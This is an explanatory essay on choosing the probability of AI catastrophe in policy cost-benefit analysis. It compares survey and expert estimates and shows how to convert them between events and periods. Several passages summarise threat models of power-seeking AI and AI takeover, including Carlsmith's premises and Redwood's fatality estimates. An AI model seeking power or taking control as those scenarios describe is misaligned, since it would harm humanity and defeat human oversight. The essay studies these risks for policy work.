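# Choosing the probability of AI catastrophe in policy cost-benefit analysis

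## What a catastrophe probability does in a policy valuation

In a cost-benefit analysis of a public policy, an analyst puts a money value on what the policy would achieve, subtracts what it would cost, and recommends the policy if the result is positive. Governments have used this method for decades on policies such as those for drinking water and road safety. More recently, a few economists and philosophers have applied it to artificial intelligence, to work out how much a society should pay, or how long it should wait, to avoid an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment.

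The calculation requires a probability for the catastrophe. A highway agency can estimate crash risk by counting past crashes, but no AI catastrophe of this kind has ever happened, so the available estimates are personal judgments. The people who offer them share no standard method, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers. People informally call such a judgment p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Published values range from less than 1 percent to more than 50 percent.

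Suppose a finance ministry hires two analysts to assess the same AI safety programme. They use the same method, agree on the cost, the effectiveness and the value of a life, and make no arithmetic errors. One puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.38 percent and advises against the programme, while the other puts it at 5 percent and advises the ministry to go ahead. Economists at the same conference can disagree as widely. *I think we will be ok*, whose title states Joshua Gans's own view, describes a conference on the economics of transformative AI where quite a few people, most of them from Silicon Valley, saw a good chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

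### The formula and its terms

The calculation behind both analysts' advice fits on one line:

**net benefit = baseline risk × share of the risk removed × value of what is lost − cost**

The policy's net benefit is NB = p × s × V − C. The baseline risk, p, is the probability of the catastrophe if the government does not adopt the policy. The share removed, s, is the fraction of that risk the policy eliminates. V is the money value of everything the catastrophe would destroy, and C is the policy's cost.

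The expected loss is p times V. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the general version, in which expected loss equals the probability of an event times the average loss if it occurs. The paper cautions that losses outside the event must be counted separately, so a safety programme that also prevents smaller accidents is worth more than the formula implies. It also notes that the formula does not determine what humanity's future is worth, so the analyst has to choose V.

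The usual choice starts from the value of a statistical life, the sum regulators use to value small reductions in the risk of death. In an example from *Mortality Risk Valuation*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), each of 100,000 people would pay up to $100 to lower their own chance of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. That $100 is each person's willingness to pay. On average, one fewer of them would die that year, and together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life. It does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. Economists infer such sums from people's behaviour, such as the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs and spending on smoke detectors.

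Ten million dollars is a round figure and is now low. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. American regulators also don't apply such a figure everywhere. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that the EPA is ending its practice of calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits.

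In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied the $10 million to AI. If a person would pay in proportion to the risk, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. The payment can reasonably exceed a year's GDP because it protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps forty years or more.

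One more term follows from the formula. Set the net benefit to zero and solve for p, and the result is the break-even probability, the baseline risk at which a policy's expected benefit equals its cost:

**break-even probability = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × value of what is lost)**

Weather forecasters have long used a simpler version, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to the early twentieth century. Suppose gritting a road costs $10,000 and ice on an untreated road does $100,000 of damage. The road crew should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 10 percent, so a 30 percent chance and a 60 percent chance lead to the same decision. For an AI policy, the formula also divides by the share of the risk that the policy removes, since no programme on offer would eliminate all of it. A road crew makes its choice on many winter nights, so luck averages out and poor forecasts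 become apparent. There are no repeated trials with extinction, so the rule has to rest on the claim that expected value is the right guide even for a choice made once.

### An illustrative programme

This example uses an invented programme and round numbers. The United States has 340 million people, whose lives are worth $3,400 trillion in total at $10 million each. A safety programme costs $3.4 trillion over ten years and removes one tenth of the baseline risk of catastrophe. The break-even probability is therefore $3.4 trillion ÷ (0.1 × $3,400 trillion), or 1 percent.

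| Baseline risk | American deaths avoided, on average | Expected benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 129,200 | $1.3 trillion | −$2.1 trillion |
| 1% | 340,000 | $3.4 trillion | 0 |
| 5% | 1.7 million | $17 trillion | +$13.6 trillion |
| 50% | 17 million | $170 trillion | about +$167 trillion |

The programme is made up, but the three risk figures around the break-even point are estimates people have given. The 0.38 percent figure is a median from superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a proven record on questions that resolve within months or a few years), 5 percent is a median from a survey of machine learning researchers, and 50 percent comes from the more worried individuals. These estimates do not all cover the same event or period, but the example treats each one as the risk the programme acts on.

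Each extra percentage point of baseline risk adds $3.4 trillion of benefit, which equals the cost of the whole programme. Wrongly rejecting the programme can also lose more than wrongly funding it. A government that funds it when the risk is negligible wastes at most $3.4 trillion, while one that rejects it when the risk is 5 percent forgoes a net benefit of $13.6 trillion.

The programme would cost $340 billion a year, or $1,000 per resident, which is large but within the range that economists discuss. Dave Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of American GDP at a little over $310 billion, and Jones regards that as roughly the least the country should spend on reducing AI risk. The programme's effectiveness is less certain, because nobody has measured what share of the risk a given sum would remove. If it removed a twentieth of the risk instead of a tenth,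 the break-even probability would double to 2 percent.

Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from small risks, and the EPA notes that its rules typically cut a person's risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. At a baseline of 5 percent, the programme stays within that range, cutting each person's risk by 1 in 2,000 a year. At 50 percent, the bottom row of the table, it cuts each person's risk by 1 in 200 a year, five times the top of the range. The formula then implies that every American, including children, would pay $500,000 for the programme, which few could afford. The total of $170 trillion is more than five years of the country's GDP. The sign of that result is safe enough, but its size is an extrapolation that no study of wages or smoke detectors supports.

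Analysts also choose how to value what the catastrophe would destroy. With the Transportation Department's $14.2 million per life, the break-even probability falls from 1 percent to about 0.7 percent, and the two analysts still disagree. Other methods change it much more. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) prices human extinction at $487 trillion to $600 trillion for the entire world, using either total world wealth or a value of $50,000 per life taken from a 2004 book by Richard Posner. With those sums, the illustrative programme's break-even probability is between about 5.7 and 7 percent, so even the analyst who believes in a 5 percent risk would reject it. But neither method is a good substitute for willingness to pay. World wealth leaves out what people's lives are worth to them, and $50,000 is one two-hundredth of the regulators' round figure. Lasting disempowerment might leave everyone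 alive, in which case no value per death would capture the harm. An analyst who wants to include it has to say how bad it would be compared with dying.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make the same kind of calculation for actual proposals in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider a package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and judge that it would lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population under 9 billion, each American's risk of death would then fall by at least 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Transportation Department's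 range at the time, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years, as if all the benefit came at the end, reduces this to $646 billion, which still exceeds the package's cost.

That chain of steps includes no baseline risk because Shulman and Thornley directly use the reduction in percentage points, which is p and s already multiplied together. The result still depends on the baseline. Elsewhere in the chapter they put the combined risk from the three sources at about 1.85 percent per decade, so a cut of 0.1 points removes roughly one eighteenth of it. Someone who accepted that share but thought the combined risk was 0.5 percent would get a benefit of about $175 billion and reject the package. On Shulman and Thornley's conservative inputs, the package breaks even at a baseline of a little over 1.1 percent per decade. They acknowledge this kind of dependence,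 noting that their estimates need not be accurate so long as the true risks exceed some low value. They also think 0.5 points is a better guess than 0.1 for what the package would achieve, and with that figure it would break even at a much lower baseline.

### Why only existing people count here

The $3,400 trillion covers Americans alive now. It leaves out people in other countries, whom the same catastrophe would kill, and everyone not yet born.

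Shulman and Thornley give two reasons for leaving out future generations when advising a democratic government. First, many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if those generations never existed. Second, the premise "overshoots", because if the loss is vast enough, almost any reduction in risk justifies almost any sacrifice by the living. They list policies that could follow and that voters would not tolerate for long: large salaries for researchers in slightly risky fields to do something else, sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilization, and cuts to Social Security and medical care to pay for it all.

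Giving even a little weight to future generations changes the illustrative result. In one variant of his model, Jones adds one future generation, as large as the present one, and values each of its members twice as much as the average living American, since a newborn has about twice as many years ahead as a 40-year-old. This triples V. The programme's break-even probability drops from 1 percent to a third of 1 percent, and at a probability of 0.38 percent the programme gains about $0.5 trillion instead of losing $2.1 trillion. The two analysts from the finance ministry would then agree. With a hundred such generations, the break-even probability is about 1 in 20,000, and hardly anyone's p(doom) is below that.

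For a person who cares enough about distant descendants, the exact probability hardly matters, but that person must accept a conclusion that most taxpayers would reject. A high risk can also be a reason to doubt a very large V. If the danger stays high century after century, humanity probably will not last long whatever happens in this decade, so the expected number of future people is much smaller than the number who could exist. Counting only people alive today avoids both problems. It is also a strict test. A safety programme that passes would pass by more if the analyst added future lives, and one that fails at 0.38 percent might still be worth funding for somebody who values the next generation.

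Leaving out benefits to foreigners also makes the test stricter. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their conservative figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worth funding for a coalition of countries that share the cost.

### How much to spend, and whether to go ahead

The illustrative programme must be accepted or rejected as a whole, so the advice changes only when the probability of catastrophe crosses a threshold. Analysts who put the probability at 2 percent and 50 percent give the same advice, while analysts who put it at 0.9 percent and 1.1 percent give opposite advice, although a wrong decision that close to the threshold does little harm.

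Spending can usually be divided, and the recommended budget then changes by degree with the risk. Suppose the government can buy further rounds of the programme at $3.4 trillion each. The first round removes a tenth of the original risk, and each later round removes half as much as the one before. The break-even probabilities of successive rounds are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 percent. At a baseline risk of 0.38 percent, the government buys nothing. At 5 percent it buys three rounds for $10.2 trillion, and at 50 percent it buys six for $20.4 trillion. The budget only doubles when the risk rises tenfold because each later round removes less risk. In Jones's spending model, too, the optimal budget grows with the risk and is zero when the risk is small enough. This is why he can tell Gilson that "you don't have to believe the probability is 90%" before acting.

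Other choices are all-or-nothing, such as whether a government lets developers build a certain kind of system or forbids it. In an earlier paper, Jones studied one such choice, in which AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a one-time risk of killing everyone, and society has to decide how large a risk it would accept. The answer is a cutoff. Society goes ahead if the risk is below it and stops if the risk is above it. The cost in the formula is now mostly the growth and longer lives that people would give up by stopping. In Stanford GSB's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* (2024), Jones cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

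For a yes-or-no decision, the analyst can work out the break-even probability and then ask only whether the risk is above it, which may be easier than estimating the risk itself. To set a budget, the analyst needs at least a rough estimate of the probability. A pause in AI development involves both kinds of choice, since a government has to decide whether to pause and, if so, for how long.

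## The available estimates and what each survey asked

The illustrative programme's three risk figures, 0.38, 5 and 50 percent, came from different people answering different questions. Some forecasters estimate the chance of human extinction, while others estimate the chance of any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Their estimates may cover the next four years or the whole future, and some apply only if AI advances very fast. An analyst who copies a number without checking these details can put the wrong risk into the formula.

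### AI researchers

The 5 percent comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers took part, 15 percent of those contacted. All had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. To avoid attracting mainly people who already worried about AI, the organisers described the topic only as the future of AI progress and paid participants about $50, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

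Each participant received one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about extinction. In the broadest version, researchers gave the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Another version added a time limit of 100 years, and the median of 655 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent. The remaining version had no time limit but specified human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause. The median of 661 answers was 10 percent and the mean was 19.4 percent.

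Taken together, these answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent, but the group gave the narrower event the higher probability. The 2022 round produced the same pattern, with medians of 5 percent for the broader question and 10 percent for the narrower one, so chance is a poor explanation. The change of wording was enough to double the median, perhaps because the outcome is easier to imagine when the question names a mechanism.

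Nearly all participants also estimated the long-run effects on humanity, assuming that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 percent among possible outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5 percent, but the mean was only 9 percent. One would expect this assumption to produce a higher mean than before. The format probably held it down, because a person who gives 70 percent to one outcome has only 30 percent left for the others.

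Each of these figures includes outcomes besides extinction. AI Impacts says it does not know how the 5 percent divides between literal extinction and disempowerment, though it sees some evidence that the extinction share is low. The illustrative programme's benefit was calculated by valuing deaths, so an analyst who enters 5 percent there assumes that everyone dies in every outcome the researchers had in mind.

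There should be a newer round by now. In July 2025, Grace told AlexChalk (2025), who had asked for more recent surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the results of the 2024 round should be out soon. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers to represent AI researchers. Those answers remain the ones to cite, although they are three years old.

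### Why the mean is three times the median

On the broadest version of the question, the middle 90 percent of the researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, as Kauk reports. The high answers pull the mean well above the median. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 45 and 70 percent. Their median is 5 percent and their mean is 15.9 percent, close to the real results. The two highest answers contribute 115 of the 159 points in the total used to calculate the mean.

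If the most worried person moves from 70 to 99 percent, the mean rises to 18.8 percent and the median stays at 5. If instead the two people who said 5 percent change their answers to 0, the mean falls by only one point, to 14.9 percent, while the median drops to 1.5 percent. Because a probability cannot go below zero, someone near the bottom of the range can pull the mean down much less than a pessimist can pull it up. The mean also barely changes when an answer moves from 0.1 percent to 0.0001 percent, even though the expected losses they imply differ a thousandfold.

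People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from one popular answer to the next. When the AI Impacts question mentioned loss of control, the median doubled from 5 to 10 percent, but the mean rose by only a fifth. The change in the median therefore probably exaggerates the effect of the wording.

The median and mean of the same answers to one survey question can lead to different policies. If the government must accept or reject the illustrative programme as a whole, both averages support accepting it. If it can buy the programme in successive rounds, the median of 5 percent justifies three rounds and the mean of 16.2 percent justifies five (the fifth only barely), a difference of $6.8 trillion.

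### Superforecasters and expert panels

The 0.38 percent estimate comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They forecast both catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as a human population below 5,000.

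Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes the medians for AI from The Economist. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.1 percent and of extinction at 0.38 percent. The AI experts gave 12 percent and 3 percent. Switching from extinction to catastrophe raises the figure four- to sixfold, nearly as much as switching from superforecasters to experts. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* puts the superforecasters' medians for 2030 at 0.01 percent for catastrophe and 0.0001 percent, or one in a million, for extinction.

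The AI Impacts question includes a world in which AI has taken permanent control but billions of people are still alive, which the tournament's definitions leave out. Some of the gap between 0.38 percent and 5 percent must come from this difference, but the published medians don't show how much.

The format of the answer can affect estimates even more than the choice of event. In a related survey, the tournament's organisers gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk in the form "1 in X". As Grace and colleagues note, the graduates' answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who gave percentages. If AI researchers reacted in the same way, their median answer of 5 percent would be very weak evidence of what they believe. AI Impacts doubts that they would, because someone whose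 real guess is 0.0001 percent, and who feels obliged to give a whole number, would write 0 or 1 rather than 5. That is a fair reply for the median, but an experiment on researchers would settle the question better.

The same institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In the panel's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, members estimated, under two scenarios, the risk that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical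 tasks. *Introducing LEAP* gives examples from the rapid scenario, such as AI completing years of research in days or weeks and developing new cures for cancer on its own.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the risk at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1, 5 and 10 percent if it is rapid. The rapid-progress estimate is about twelve times the slow-progress one for 2030 and five times for the later dates.

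Experts also gave estimates without either condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists their medians as 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The 2100 figure equals the AI researchers' median, but the two surveys asked about different events. Human extinction would count in both. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity and left the survivors in charge would count only in the LEAP survey, and disempowerment without deaths would count only in the AI Impacts survey.

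Most panel members probably regarded the rapid scenario as unlikely. In the previous survey, a few weeks earlier, the median expert expected AI that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation to arrive in 2050, assuming it comes this century. The rapid scenario requires more than that, twenty years sooner. An analyst who thinks AI is already on the rapid path should start from the 10 percent figure, because the unconditional 5 percent gives considerable weight to slower progress, which this analyst has ruled out.

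The institute's summary gives no superforecaster median for the catastrophe question, and the tournament is a poor guide to what it might be. LEAP members also estimated the chance of a much smaller event by 2050, an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters' median was 70 percent, higher than the experts' 62 percent.

Some LEAP members gave lower figures because they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before a tenth of humanity died. An analyst who uses the panel's forecast as the baseline risk when valuing one of those rules will understate its benefit, because the forecast already reflects some chance that such rules will be adopted.

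Another expert study produced much higher near-term figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes three rounds of questions put to 272 AI experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The LEAP experts gave 0.3 percent for a catastrophe by 2030. The two groups almost certainly had different scales of harm in mind. False information is among the five risks the MIT study's experts rated most severe, and few people would expect it to kill a tenth of humanity. The 10 percent figure therefore cannot serve as a baseline risk of existential catastrophe.

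### People who already worry about AI

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers, which ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. Many of them work on AI safety, and others often cite the result as a figure for AI, but the question did not name a cause, so a respondent who feared nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would also include those risks. One attendee put extinction alone below 10 percent and thought disempowerment considerably more likely.

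A public audience can be even more pessimistic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the broadest AI Impacts question. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range and the mean was 50.5 percent. The comparison with the researchers' 16.2 percent is loose because the attendees had chosen to come to an event on the subject, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses and offered ranges instead of a blank.

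In both groups the mean is much closer to the median than it was among AI researchers. At the summit the mean is about a third above the median, and at Harvard the two are nearly equal. When the typical answer is around 50 percent, answers can fall about as far below it as above it, so very high and very low answers largely cancel out in the mean.

### Company leaders and insiders

The people who build the most advanced systems have also offered estimates, mostly in interviews and social media posts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as giving a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In September 2025 he said 25 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute presents that figure as the chance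 of human extinction within the next few decades, a narrower event than the one he described earlier. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who works outside the companies, gave a 20 percent probability in 2023 that AI "turns out catastrophic".

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues really do believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes his post as a sign that the term "P(doom)" has become mainstream. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that a colleague of Hubinger's had just resigned over similar concerns. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that the same month Neel Nanda, a research scientist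 at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high".

Hubinger's statement is the closest of these to the estimate required for the illustrative programme. He refers to everyone dying within a decade, which matches the programme's ten-year period. At 10 percent, the programme's expected benefit is $34 trillion, ten times its cost. But "above 10 percent" is a lower limit, so it is enough to establish that the programme passes the cost-benefit test, but not to calculate how large a budget his view would support.

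Some warnings from insiders contain no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader might take that to mean 2 percent and another 30 percent. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This ranks the threat against others without estimating its probability, so a person could agree with him and still think the threat small.

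Lists of p(doom) figures leave out these differences. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, lists Christiano at 46 percent, Elon Musk at 10 to 30 percent and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 percent, but does not give an event or a period for any of its figures. Its list relies partly on Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI. An analyst can use such a list to see who has given a number, but should look up the original statement before using the number in a calculation.

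### The highest and lowest figures

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published one of the few estimates above 50 percent with a clear period and condition. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the group puts the chance of an irreversible loss of human control at 75 percent over a "takeoff" that nobody slows down. The takeoff starts when an AI system can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group expects such a takeoff to last a year and a half.

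The 75 percent figure is a judgment in a worked example, and it applies only if AI reaches the starting point and developers then go ahead at full speed. An analyst who thinks either step is uncertain would have to lower it. One advantage over the LEAP forecasts is that it assumes no government intervenes, which makes it closer to a baseline risk in the formula's sense.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, at above 95 percent, Dan Hendrycks, another safety researcher, at above 80 percent, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also state a condition in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Extinction could still be unlikely overall, because governments might prevent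 anyone from building superintelligence, as the two want. But a policy that would prevent this should be compared with what would happen without it, and on their view the probability of catastrophe in that case would still be very high.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and prominent sceptic, is at the other end of the list. His estimate is less than 0.01 percent, which is less than a thirty-eighth of the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. At that probability, the illustrative $3.4 trillion programme would have an expected benefit of less than $34 billion, or less than a hundredth of its cost.

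### Estimates from language models

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading language models for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity. The median answer was 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times those of the LEAP experts on a similar question. The models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent.

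Kauk put the broadest AI Impacts question to 241 models in November 2026 and found a median of 10 percent and a mean of 10.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, far narrower than the researchers' range of 0 to 70 percent. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 percent of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their answers probably reflect an average of what people have written. Pooling their answers with the AI researchers' would count many of the same opinions twice.

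### The figures side by side

All figures in the table are for harm caused by AI, except the summit's, which covers harm from any cause. "None" in the condition column means respondents made their own assumptions about how AI would develop and how governments would react.

| Source | Event | Period | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
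| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 100 years | None | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | No limit | None | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | Long run | Machines outperform workers at every task | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | None | Median 0.38% |
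| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | None | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Death of over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | None | Median 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Death of over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | None | Median 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Death of over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | None | Median 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Death of over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Median 2% |
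| LEAP experts, 2026 | Death of over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | Median 10% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | By 2100 | None | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Dario Amodei, before September 2025 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | Not stated | None | 10–25% |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Death of all humans | Next decade | None | Above 10% |
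| Neel Nanda, September 2026 | Extinction | Not stated | None | At least 10% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | Takeoff of 1.5 years | Full-speed development | 75% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, listed in 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Above 95% |
| Yann LeCun, listed in 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Below 0.01% |
| Four language models, September 2026 | Death of at least 10% of humanity | By 2100 | None | Median 12.3% |
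| 241 language models, November 2026 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | None | Median 10%, mean 10.2% |

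## Putting estimates on a common event and time period

The formula for the illustrative programme requires the chance that AI kills everyone during the programme's ten years if the government does not fund it. The AI researchers' 5 percent covers a century and includes disempowerment, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent runs to 2100. An analyst therefore has to adjust both figures for the event, the period, any condition attached to the forecast, and the safety efforts the forecaster expected, and some of these adjustments change the figure tenfold.

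### The event

People who nearly agree about a severe AI disaster can disagree enormously about an existential one. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the 2022 tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, also lists an estimate for 2070 by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He multiplied four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

- 65 percent that people can build AI systems able to plan and act strategically, at a feasible cost
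- 80 percent that they have strong incentives to do so
- 40 percent that safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power but still look attractive to deploy
- 65 percent that some deployed systems then seek power in ways that do, say, more than $1 trillion of damage

Carlsmith's product is about 14 percent. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports a product of about 10 percent from superforecasters' estimates of the same premises. The gap is much larger for an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith puts at 5 percent and the superforecasters at about 0.2 percent, a 25-fold difference. The choice of event matters as much within a single method. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared advanced AI with precedents such as corporations and human intelligence. The average chance by 2070 was between 0.03 and 4 percent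 for human extinction, but between 16 and 26 percent for AI control over the resources humans now hold.

To put different events on one scale, the analyst multiplies each event's probability by the share of the total loss it would cause. The superforecasters' 2.13 percent for a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity includes their 0.38 percent for extinction, which leaves roughly 1.75 percent for disasters with many survivors. The forecasters did not say how many people those disasters would kill, so the analyst has to assume a figure. If they killed a quarter of humanity on average, they would add 0.44 percentage points, and the superforecasters' equivalent extinction risk would be about 0.8 percent, about double the figure usually quoted.

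Estimates of disempowerment are harder to convert into deaths. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* supposes that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power, and guesses that this leads to extinction in 25 percent of cases. In the other 75 percent, about 35 percent of people die, so the expected death toll is about half of humanity. Many people survive in this estimate because keeping them alive would take very little of the systems' resources, so even a slight motive to do so might be enough. The paper puts the chance of a slight motive at about 85 percent. One reader replied that 10 to 15 percent was the most he could justify, which would push the expected death toll towards 90 percent of humanity.

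Redwood argues that whether the expected toll is 25 or 90 percent should have little effect on what anyone does, since a takeover would ruin humanity's future either way. But the difference matters a lot to a finance ministry that counts only deaths among people now alive. In expected deaths, a 5 percent chance of takeover is equivalent to a 1.25 percent chance of extinction with the lower toll and a 4.5 percent chance with the higher one. The ministry can also count the harm to survivors. If half of humanity dies and the rest lose a fifth of what their lives are worth to them, the takeover causes 60 percent of the loss from extinction.

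Extinction figures leave out part of the existential risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides that risk into the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe times the chance that humanity never recovers, and the probability of a permanent loss without such a catastrophe. In the tournament, the AI experts put the probability of catastrophe at 12 percent and of extinction at 3 percent, which implies that about a quarter of catastrophes would leave no survivors. The 3 percent excludes outcomes in which survivors can never rebuild or people gradually hand over control without a disaster.

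It can also be unclear which causes an estimate covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord, a philosopher, gave "unaligned AI" a 1 in 10 chance of causing existential catastrophe within a century without making clear whether this includes deliberate misuse. An analyst valuing a policy against misuse therefore cannot tell how much of the 10 percent the policy addresses.

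### The period

To move a probability from one period to another, the analyst converts it to a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe by the end of the period is

**P = 1 − exp(−H)**

If the hazard is a constant h per year for t years, then H = h × t, and h = −ln(1 − P) ÷ t. Health economists use the same conversion. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies* uses it to convert two-year probabilities of complications after hip and knee replacements into one-year probabilities.

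For the superforecasters' 0.38 percent between 2022 and 2100, H is 0.0038. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is 0.00049 per decade, or a risk of about 0.05 percent. For 5 percent over 100 years, H is 0.0513, and the risk per decade is about 0.5 percent. Simple division gives nearly the same answers because the risks are small, but it is inaccurate for larger ones. A 10 percent risk in each of ten decades gives a total risk of 65 percent, not 100 percent, because the catastrophe can happen in a given decade only if humanity has survived until then. The AI researchers' answers to the question with no time limit cannot be converted to a risk per decade, because the question gives no value for t.

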